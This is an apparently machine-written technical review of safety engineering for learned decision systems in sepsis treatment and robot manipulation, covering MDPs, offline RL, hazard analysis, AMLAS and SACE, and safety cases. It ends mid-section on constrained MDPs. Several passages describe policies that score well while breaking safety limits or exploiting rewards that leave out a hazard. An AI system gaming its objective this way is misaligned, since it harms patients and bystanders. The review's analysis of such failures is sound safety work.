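# Safety and Reliability Requirements for Learned Decision Systems in Healthcare and Robotics

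## Learned decision systems and what it means for them to be safe

A learned decision system chooses actions using a rule that a computer derived from data or from practice. The action may be a drug dose or an insulin rate in a hospital, or the next small movement of a robot's arm. Engineers call the rule a policy. It takes in what the system observes, such as a patient's blood pressure or the position of a person's hand, and returns an action or a recommended action. Most medical AI only reads a scan or estimates a risk, and a person decides what to do. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the healthcare work, distinguishes between asking "what will happen" and asking "what should be done". A wrong action can do harm directly, while a wrong prediction does harm only if someone acts on it. A wrong action also changes the situation from which the next decision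 starts.

### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually model sequential decision problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. At each step t, a policy π chooses action a in the current state s with probability π(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s, a, s′), and the step yields a reward R_t, a number that scores the outcome. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

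The return is the sum of rewards over the whole sequence, with later rewards scaled down:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.95 if it comes after 5 steps and about 0.82 if it comes after 20. A lower γ reduces later rewards more, so it favours quick results. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

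"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier events. This assumption does not obviously hold for patients. The system's designer has to include everything relevant from the patient's history in the description of the present state, because the policy cannot use anything left out.

### Sepsis dosing

Sepsis is organ failure that arises when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. It plays a part in roughly one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, drugs that raise it. The right balance between the two is still disputed, which is part of what attracts machine learning researchers to the problem.

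In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) set out the problem using records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. The state consists of 47 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, summarised over four-hour blocks. The researchers divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, one for no dose and four for the quarters of the range that physicians had prescribed. This gives 25 possible actions every four hours. The reward is zero until the end of the record, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

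The dose levels are coarse. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), a related study with slightly different vasopressor levels, divides fluid doses per four hours at 100, 270, 500 and 960 mL. The top level covers everything above 960 mL, so a recommendation from it does not distinguish one litre from three. Researchers still use the 25-action grid despite this coarseness. The 2018 AI Clinician study made it popular, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses it with 48 variables.

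*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds a simulator by estimating the transition probabilities from patient records. It groups the records of about 17,000 patients into 716 states and counts the transitions between them. If doctors took action a in state s 200 times, and the patient was in state s′ four hours later in 30 of those cases, then p(s, a, s′) is 30/200, or 0.15. Survival earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so with γ set to 1, the expected return is the probability of survival. In this simulator, the best possible policy has a survival probability of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the policy estimated from the doctors' actions.

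A policy that picks doses at random also scores 0.78. The simulator replaces any treatment that doctors rarely gave in a given state with a random choice among the ones they gave often, so a random policy cannot give very unusual treatments. Its score therefore does not show that dosing is unimportant. The 0.88 deserves similar caution, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real treatment from their model.

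### A robot arm beside a person

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) studied a six-jointed robot arm on a table where a person is working. The arm has to reach a given position without hitting the person. The same mathematical model covers both problems, but they differ in almost every detail.

| | Sepsis dosing (Gottesman and colleagues) | Robot arm (Thumm and Althoff) |
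|---|---|---|
| State | 47 measurements from the patient's record | Joint positions and speeds, the goal, the position of the gripper and of the person's wrists and head |
| Action | One of 25 pairs of doses | The next target position for each joint |
| Time between decisions | 4 hours | For example, a fifth of a second |
| Reward | Survival or death, at the end | −1 for every step until the arm reaches the goal |

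In Thumm and Althoff's system, the arm's reward has no term for the person. A separate component provides the safety by checking each movement and stopping the arm if necessary.

### Three ways to learn a policy

In online reinforcement learning, the computer runs its current policy, records what happened, adjusts the policy and runs it again. Most of the well-known successes of reinforcement learning, such as those in games, used this method. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline reinforcement learning as training a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded decisions, with no contact with the world until training is over. Imitation learning drops the reward and trains the policy to copy human demonstrators, so its performance depends on their skill.

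To do better than the doctors in the records it learns from, a policy must act differently from them, and the records may hold little evidence on how that would have turned out. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. With no records of very sick patients left untreated, the algorithm rated that untried option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad outcomes.

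This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. Some of the shift comes from outside, as when a hospital changes its protocols or someone moves the lights above a robot. The policy can also cause it. Suppose a policy copies an expert and errs in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert visited. One error takes it to a situation the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and may keep erring. Levine and colleagues restate a 2011 result by Ross and co-workers that, over H steps, the best guarantee on the number of errors grows as H²ε. If the expert can also label the situations that the learner itself gets into, the guarantee improves to Hε. For three days of sepsis care, H is 18, and an error rate of 1% gives about 3.2 errors under the H²ε guarantee and 0.18 under the Hε guarantee (leaving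 aside a constant). For 20 seconds of arm movement at five decisions a second, H is 100, and the H²ε guarantee allows 100 errors, so it doesn't rule out an error at every step. These are worst cases, and actual policies often do much better. The Hε guarantee, however, requires letting the learner act and make mistakes.

Robots can learn by practising. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on eight tasks, such as pouring, folding towels and juicing oranges, using the three methods in sequence. Policies that only imitated human operators succeeded in 45% or 68% of attempts on average, depending on the type of camera data. A second stage raised this to 92%, and a short period of online practice raised it to 100%. Lei and colleagues call the second stage offline, but it was not strictly so, because the robot gathered fresh attempts between rounds. The robots made about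 7,000 practice attempts in some 85 hours. More recent methods need less practice. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports 100% success on an easy peg-insertion task and 92% on a harder cable task after ten minutes of online training, with people stepping in to correct the robot.

A treatment policy cannot get comparable practice on patients. Levine and colleagues write that using a partially trained policy on patients "would be out of the question", and that offline learning may be the only viable path. Such practice would also require too many patients. In Choudhary and colleagues' simulator, five standard algorithms needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients before their results settled, while the real dataset behind the simulator had about 17,000. A simulator also helps less here than in robotics, because the physics of a rigid arm is well understood independently of any dataset, whereas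 this simulated patient is derived from the same records as the policy and has the same gaps.

The contrast between the sectors is real, but we think it is easy to overstate. Robots can practise freely on objects such as pegs and towels but not on people, and simulated people are crude. In one study of a robot that takes objects from a person's hand, the simulated hand was a flat plate weighing half a kilogram.

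### Safety, reliability and responsibility

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm if nobody controls it, such as a fast-moving robot arm within reach of a face. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A system is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm. It is reliable if it does its task consistently. Responsibility here covers whether the system treats people fairly, whether someone can explain its decisions and whether someone is answerable for them. A system can be safe, reliable or responsible without being the other two, though people often use these words interchangeably.

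*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can earn a high reward and still be unsafe. The study trained an arm in simulation to pick small objects off a flat-plate hand, with a limit of 50 newtons on how hard it could press. When the reward covered only reaching the object, the policy collected the highest total reward of any version but broke the force limit in 52% of runs. Adding a reward for gentle contact cut violations to 13%. Doubling the weight on gentleness made the arm overly cautious. Adding further terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand brought violations down to 0.2%, with about 87% of attempts successful.

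Whether a 0.2% violation rate is acceptable depends on the harm and on how often the robot does the task. At 500 handovers a day, that rate means an average of one violation a day. A factory might accept this if a violation causes only a moment's discomfort, which is how Mulkana and colleagues interpret the 50-newton limit, but no factory should accept it if a violation means a blow to the head. Thumm and Althoff argue that even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable around people.

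Published reliability figures may not account for harm. Lei and colleagues use "reliability" to mean success rate. During training on most tasks, an attempt earned a reward of zero whether it ran out of time or the operator halted it for safety, so the main reward did not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. They also did not test their fastest policy on one of the eight tasks, for safety reasons, so its 100% average success rate covers only the other seven.

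Safety and reliability are harder to separate in medicine. A robot arm can be made safe, though useless, by stopping it, but withholding treatment from a patient with septic shock is itself a decision that can kill. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, complain that engineers often reduce safety to robustness, meaning steady technical performance, without tracing how a technical failure would affect a patient.

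Responsibility can be missing even where the other two are present. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes a policy that allocates a scarce service, such as outreach calls. Each decision carries little risk for the individual, yet the policy may repeatedly pass over the same groups. It can also be unclear who answers for a decision. Habli and colleagues start from two traditional conditions for holding a person morally responsible: control over the action and sufficient understanding of it. A doctor who follows a sepsis recommendation controls the final choice but not how the software reached its advice, and may have no way to find out. The developers never see the patient. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets both conditions. Legal liability is a separate matter. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI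 deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes it from the clinician's duties, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations, and finds all four poorly specified.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Makers of safety-critical software normally write down what the program must do, write code to do it, and show which lines of code meet which requirement. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires this tracing in both directions. A neural network can't be traced this way because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no line of code specifies what happens when, for example, blood pressure falls. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report that calls the resulting link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

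The same paper objects that some AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs, which makes repeat testing ineffective. That seems less of a problem here, since the 2021 sepsis policy, for example, always recommends the same dose in the same state. A policy over 716 states could even be printed as a table for a clinician to read in full. The clinician would still struggle to say whether it was safe, because a dose that is right once may be harmful the fifth time in a row, as fluid builds up in the tissues. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that it is hard to call a single action in a single state safe or unsafe, and that assessors have to look at sequences.

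Those sequences depend on the policy. The same set of scans can fairly test any program that reads scans, but a policy that doses differently from past doctors will put patients in conditions that past records seldom contain. Zhao suggests using how far a new policy departs from past practice as an indication of how much of the proposed treatment is untested.

Habli and colleagues also doubt that anyone can write a complete requirement for good sepsis treatment. Their example is fluid loss that can't be recorded electronically. A policy that relies on the incomplete record may recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

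### How much authority the system has

How much this matters depends on what the system may do without a person. At the lowest level of autonomy, it gives advice and a clinician decides, as with a sepsis recommender. At the next level, it acts while a person watches and can step in, as in much robot training. At the highest level, it acts independently. The juicing robot that Lei and colleagues put in a shopping mall served customers for about seven hours, and some insulin pumps adjust their own rate overnight. Surgical robotics has its own, finer scale. Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence.

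A system that only gives advice is not automatically safer than one that acts on its own. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which clinicians gain little from the system if they work out their own answer every time, but provide no real check on it if they accept its advice unexamined. In either case, an assessor can no longer judge the software alone, because the software and the clinician together determine the patient's treatment. The time between decisions also matters. Clinicians can get a second opinion when doses are four hours apart, but someone supervising a robot arm that picks a new target every fifth of a second has no time to review each choice and can do little more than be ready to press the stop button.

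## From hazards to testable requirements and a safety case

Because software and clinician together determine a patient's treatment, a safety assessment has to start with how the two will work together. Safety engineers usually describe the work first, then look for hazards in it, trace each hazard to its causes and write requirements that control those causes. Next they build or change the system, test it and set out the argument that it is safe. In practice, they often have to go back several steps after a bad test result. A safety requirement is a testable condition that a system must meet to keep a named hazard under control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

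*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applies this order to a previously published reinforcement learning policy that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses.

### Finding hazards in the workflow

In the workflow that Jia and colleagues designed, a doctor chooses the doses, sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory software shows its recommendation first, but the team asked for the doctor's choice first so that later trials could measure how much the software changes doctors' decisions, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

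The team looked for hazards using guidewords, a technique from the chemical industry in which engineers ask how each flow of material through a plant could depart from what they intended. SHARD, a variant for computer systems, applies five guidewords to each flow of information. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and one intensive care consultant applied them to the delivery of vasopressors.

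| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | The patient gets no vasopressor |
| Commission | The patient gets a vasopressor without needing one |
| Early | Set aside |
| Late | The vasopressor is delayed |
| Incorrect | The patient gets the wrong vasopressor, a wrong single dose, or a sudden change between two consecutive doses |

The team set "early" aside because researchers still disagree about whether giving vasopressors earlier helps. The choice is reasonable, but it shows a limit of the technique. A guideword prompts people to consider a deviation, but they must know the right treatment to judge whether the deviation is harmful.

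Jia and colleagues then focused on sudden changes of dose, a hazard that checking doses one at a time would miss. Doctors normally change vasopressor doses gradually. The concentration of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, halves within seconds or minutes as the body clears it, so a change of dose acts fast. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, kidney failure or a heart attack, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure, a disturbed heart rhythm or a stroke.

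Working backwards through the workflow, the team listed 19 possible causes. Six arise at the bedside, such as a kinked line, a failed pump or a nurse's miscalculation. Three arise when the doctor decides, such as accepting a sharp change that the policy recommended. Five lie in the policy's design and training, and five in its input data, such as test results from the wrong patient. Retraining the policy can directly address only the five design and training causes. The other 14 need different controls, such as pump alarms, staff training and a better user interface.

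### Writing requirements and changing the policy

The team wrote one main requirement for the policy, R0 ("Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice"), and five supporting ones.

| | Requirement, in brief | How the team first met it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The description of the patient's state must be detailed enough to control sudden changes | 47 measurements, including treatment already received |
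| R2 | The reward must reflect the desired clinical outcome | +15 for survival to 90 days and −15 for death, with smaller rewards based on organ failure and blood lactate |
| R3 | The cost function, the quantity that training minimises, must penalise hazardous behaviour | A standard cost function with a limit on extreme estimates |
| R4 | Developers must tune the training settings on separate validation data | Manual tuning |
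| R5 | Developers must select patients by recognised criteria | The current clinical definition of sepsis |

To test R0, Jia and colleagues defined a hazardous sudden change as a difference of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between consecutive vasopressor doses. Doctors usually regard doses above 0.5 as high. The policy's five dose levels have medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between no drug and the top level, in either direction, exceeds the threshold. The team then checked whether the treatment of each of 2,160 test patients included at least one such jump.

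The original policy produced a jump for 756 patients (35%), compared with 60 (3%) in the doctors' records. Only counting the jumps exposed this problem. By the team's account, the policy had already met R1 to R5, but those requirements use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", so a developer can claim to meet them without measuring any hazard.

The team made two changes. They added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the description of the patient's state, in place of a variable for elapsed time, so that the policy could take it into account. They also added a penalty to the cost function, which became:

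L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Here Q(s, a; θ) is a neural network's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards, and θ is the network's parameters. The term before λ₁ measures the error in that estimate, and the λ₁ term discourages implausibly large estimates. The λ₂ term is new. In it, V_change is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous dose, and the penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75. For a jump from no drug to the top level, the penalty is λ₂ × (0.786 − 0.75), or 0.036λ₂. The developers choose λ₂ to set the penalty's weight.

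After retraining, 170 patients (8%) had a jump, 77.5% fewer than under the original policy, and Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met R0. We find this conclusion hard to assess because 8% is still nearly three times the doctors' rate and R0 does not define "close". The modified policy would have met a limit of 10% of patients but not one of 5%. To be testable, R0 needed such a limit to be set before the test.

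The definition of a jump also excludes some large drops in dose. A drop from the top level (0.786) to the lowest non-zero level (0.04) is a change of 0.746, just under the limit, so a 95% reduction in one step would not count. The penalty uses the same limit, so training does not discourage such drops. Some of the improvement could therefore come from jumps that became just small enough to fall below the limit. Counting jumps at a second, lower limit would show whether this happened.

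### Four unsafe scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined unsafe treatment by both the dose and the patient's condition. They studied the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis policy, and used expert opinion and medical literature to define four scenarios of underdosing or overdosing. Their definitions use mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure in the arteries) and central venous pressure (a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation), both in millimetres of mercury.

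| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition arose | Share in which doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
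| D | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

The records held 984,269 decision points. By these definitions, doctors made unsafe decisions at 21,489 of them, or about 2.2%, and the original AI Clinician recommended unsafe decisions at 20,079. Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a decision in the records matched one of the scenarios, and retrained the policy. They chose 30 by trial and error. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

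More than half of that 12% was there before the retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 unsafe recommendations, about one in 17 of those the original policy made. This is a modest effect for a penalty aimed at exactly these decisions. Festor and colleagues also counted decisions in the records they had used to train the policy, so their counts don't show how it would perform with new patients. Jia and colleagues used separate test patients.

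Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have no clear, agreed limit for low or high blood pressure, and that venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid status, though the best in their data. They repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressure limits. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D at every limit tested, and the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The ranking of the AI Clinician and the doctors is therefore more trustworthy than the total numbers of unsafe decisions, which depend on the limits chosen.

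We think missing context is a more serious problem. In scenario A, doctors made the supposedly unsafe decision more than half the time. Either intensive care doctors neglect low blood pressure on a large scale, or the definition includes many patients whom doctors had reason not to treat. Festor and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients probably also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. Scenario B has the same problem, because doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages.

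Festor and colleagues compared how often doctors and the policy broke a set of expert rules, but did not examine whether patients fared worse after the decisions labelled unsafe. Fewer violations mean fewer deaths only if the rules are right for the patients concerned. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which the researchers interpret as treatment for neglected low blood pressure. They may be right, but scenario A labels a decision unsafe only if the patient gets no vasopressor at all, so even the smallest dose avoids the label, whether or not it is enough to help.

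The scenarios also cover only a few of the ways to harm a patient with these drugs. Festor and colleagues mention giving fluids rapidly to people with heart failure as one hazard that a finished system would have to handle. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. Some decisions are dangerous enough that a developer should count how often the system makes them before any patient is involved, even if the count is weak evidence of benefit.

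### AMLAS, stage by stage

Festor and colleagues took their procedure from AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template for one part of the safety case.

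1. Scoping. Engineers describe the whole system, its surroundings and the role of the learned component. They decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, and word them without reference to machine learning. A backup device or a human check may reduce what the component has to achieve alone.
2. Requirements. Engineers translate these into measurable conditions on the model. The conditions must cover performance and robustness, which here means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Experts or simulations then check that the translation has kept the original intent.
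3. Data. The team specifies what data it needs and collects three separate sets, for development, internal testing and verification. The data must be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, record their choices and reasons in a log, and select a model with the internal test data.
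5. Verification. The chosen model faces data that played no part in its development. Mathematical proof can add to the tests where it is feasible.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the full system, check that the system still meets its safety requirements, and keep a log of erroneous outputs.

The process produces considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. Festor and colleagues left out the data management and deployment stages.

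The translation in stage 2 is the hardest part to get right. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements they write. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this translation for a camera system that recognises stop signs. The car must stop comfortably, so the engineers work out from its top speed and worst braking that the camera system must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. They turn this and two related requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, which the system must achieve across stated levels of rain, fog and glare.

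This works because a person can mark each frame right or wrong, which nobody can do for each sepsis dose. Hawkins and colleagues say that AMLAS focuses mainly on models trained from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by practice and generates its own data. Their stage 3 therefore produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three datasets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.

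They tested the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal among hazardous zones and one obstacle. The vehicle had to arrive before its energy ran out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. These limits are for demonstration, and a real operator would be unlikely to accept them.

| | Limit | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
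|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in hazardous zones | 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but broke two limits when it started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should go back to stage 3. The result supports deliberately testing difficult cases, but chance could explain part of it. A success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 trials, and the margin is about 6 points with 250 trials, so the narrow pass and the narrow failure on reaching the goal are both uncertain. The increase in time spent in hazardous zones looks like a clearer decline in performance.

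Even this small example has gaps between the intent and the test. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the reported trial result is an average of 15.5, and many missions could still have taken well over 20. The team also wrote its requirements as logical formulas for automatic checking. The published formulas swap the codes for arriving and colliding, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only if the codes are switched back, so this is probably a slip in the write-up, of the kind the stage 2 check is meant to catch.

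### Whole robots and other autonomous systems

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. The York group wrote a companion method, SACE, for the whole system. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), sets out eight stages. Engineers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and write requirements for the behaviour of the whole system. They then divide these requirements among its parts, justify the design, and look for new failures that the design could introduce. The seventh stage deals with what happens if the system leaves its intended surroundings, and the eighth deals with verification. Engineers can use AMLAS for the parts that use machine learning.

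Describing the surroundings takes care. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office, where a description that lists "doors" is inadequate if some doors are glass, because laser sensors may not detect glass.

To find hazards, SACE combines the real situation, what the system has detected and what it decides to do. This is part of the published analysis for a mobile robot that may have an object in its path:

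| Object in the path | Robot detects it | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Slow down but continue | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go around | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

The guidewords from the sepsis analysis also apply here. Continuing towards an object is an omission, since the robot fails to stop. Stopping for an object that isn't there is a commission. Braking too close to an object counts as "late". The table lists the same collision both with and without detection, so a better sensor would remove only one of its causes.

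Severity depends on who is in the way. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that an impact which bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor would make the impact harder because the wheels slip. An engineer can turn this into a requirement with one of the sentence templates in SACE: when a person is in its path, the robot shall stop before touching them. Making that testable takes a calculation. A robot moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration b, needs a stopping distance of:

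d = vt + v²/(2b)

For example, if the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it travels 0.3 metres while reacting and 1.125 metres while braking. Its sensors must therefore reliably detect people about 1.43 metres away. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance grows to 2.55 metres. The engineers can require longer-range detection, or limit the robot to 1.1 metres per second on wet floors, which brings the distance back to 1.43 metres. SACE calls this kind of restriction a reduced operating domain.

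Sepsis dosing has no equivalent of this formula. The robot's engineers can derive their number from physics and measure each quantity in the formula, while Jia and colleagues had to base theirs on doctors' usual practice. A safe default is also harder to find in medicine. In the SACE example of an autonomous insulin pump, even keeping the current rate is hazardous if the patient's blood sugar is rising. If the pump loses its connection to the patient's records, one suggested restriction is to block rate changes until the connection returns or a clinician acts.

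Neither method specifies how safe a system must be. AMLAS suggests deriving the required level from an existing system, published standards or the views of people who know the setting. SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input and leaves how to choose one to separate guidance. Some of the sample requirements are also hard to test. One requires that an insulin pump's alarms not "unnecessarily distract" intensive care nurses, but gives no measure of distraction.

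### The safety case and its critics

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using the standard Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, the narrower claims that together should support it are below, and the evidence, such as test results, is at the bottom. Notes on the side record the setting, the assumptions and the reasons for dividing a claim in a particular way. A diamond marks any claim that still lacks support.

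The top claim in Jia and colleagues' safety case is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors for sepsis is under control. It divides into one claim for each treatment, and the vasopressor claim divides again by hazard. For the hazard of a sudden dose change, the argument relies on six barriers: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, the design of the policy, the choice of patient data, the evaluation, and information that helps doctors interpret the advice. The team identified these barriers with bow-tie diagrams, which show the causes of an event on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers in between. Diamonds in the tree mark the claims about fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards as undeveloped, so the published case supports a conclusion about only one hazard of one treatment.

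*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four criticisms of safety cases from earlier work: too little guidance on how to build a good argument, confirmation bias, dependence on a strong regulatory culture, and poor treatment of uncertainty. Confirmation bias is the most damaging, because the organisation that wants to use a system usually writes its safety case. Its staff start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it.

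The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. They had treated the case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard.

Defenders of safety cases reply that authors should look for reasons each claim might be false, write them down, and either answer them or leave them visibly open. Both York methods allow for this to some extent. Their templates mark where authors must argue separately for confidence in something the case relies on, such as the completeness of the hazard list. Paterson and colleagues also want the people who gather verification data to adopt an adversarial mindset.

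Jia and colleagues' safety case is open to specific doubts of this kind. They discovered the sudden changes and measured the improvement on the same 2,160 patients, so the 8% might not hold for others. Repeating the measurement on a fresh set of records could answer that. Another doubt concerns the barrier meant to help doctors interpret the advice. Its evidence is a ranking of the measurements that best predict whether the policy recommends any vasopressor at all, with the organ failure score first. The ranking ignores dose size, so it gives a doctor little help in noticing a sudden change. The safety case would need different evidence for this barrier, or an argument that the other five are enough without it.

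The bias remains if the developers who write down the doubts also choose which ones to record and when to call them answered. Someone outside the development team must be able to add to the list, and needs access to the data and the policy to do it well. For instance, an outsider could recount the dose changes with a limit of 0.7 instead of 0.75, which would include the drops from the top level to the lowest non-zero one.

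## Training a policy under safety constraints

Developers can build a safety requirement into training so that the policy rarely proposes a hazardous action. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the hazard occurs, as Festor and colleagues did for unsafe doses. Training maximises the total reward, so extra reward elsewhere can make up for the penalty.

Suppose training can produce one of two policies. Policy A has an expected return of 10 and harms someone in 8% of episodes, where an episode is one complete run, such as a patient's stay or a robot's attempt at a task. Policy B has an expected return of 8 and harms someone in 2% of episodes. With a penalty of p points per harm, A scores 10 − 0.08p and B scores 8 − 0.02p. If p is 30, A scores 7.6 and B scores 7.4, so training produces the more dangerous policy even though the penalty for one harm is three times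 A's expected return. If p is 40, A scores 6.8 and B scores 7.2, so training produces B.

The scores are equal at a penalty of 33.3, which does not depend on how severe the harm is. If a better version of A had a return of 12, the break-even penalty would double to 66.7. Zhao therefore advises against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because "optimization can trade them away". Very large penalties can also make a policy too conservative to do its job.

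### Rewards that leave something out

A penalty also covers only the hazards that someone thought to include. Zhao notes that a reward for short hospital stays can favour discharging patients too early, and that a reward for taking medicine as prescribed ignores whether the medicine helps. A policy that exploits these omissions can still be optimal under its reward.

An experiment in *SafeDojo* (2026) shows how large the gap between completing a task and completing it safely can be for robots. It used vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, to control a real robot arm. The arm had to complete five tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with a box in the way. The starting model, trained only on collision-free demonstrations, succeeded in 20% of all attempts and succeeded without touching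 the box in 10%. Further training with WoVR, which rewards task success and has no safety constraint, raised completion to 66% but safe completion to only 22%, so the arm touched the box in two thirds of its successful attempts.

Standard robot benchmarks can also miss unsafe behavior. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored existing simulated tasks against limits on contact force, tilting a held object, moving bystander objects and other hazards. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks on average, yet each broke at least one limit in 18–28% of attempts. Some of these violations are minor, since pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres counts. Further training with the benchmark's safety labels raised one model's share of safe attempts on one group of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%.

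### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. Each step has a reward R_t and a cost C_t, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The developer sets a limit d, and training looks for the policy that solves:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗR_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗC_t] ≤ d

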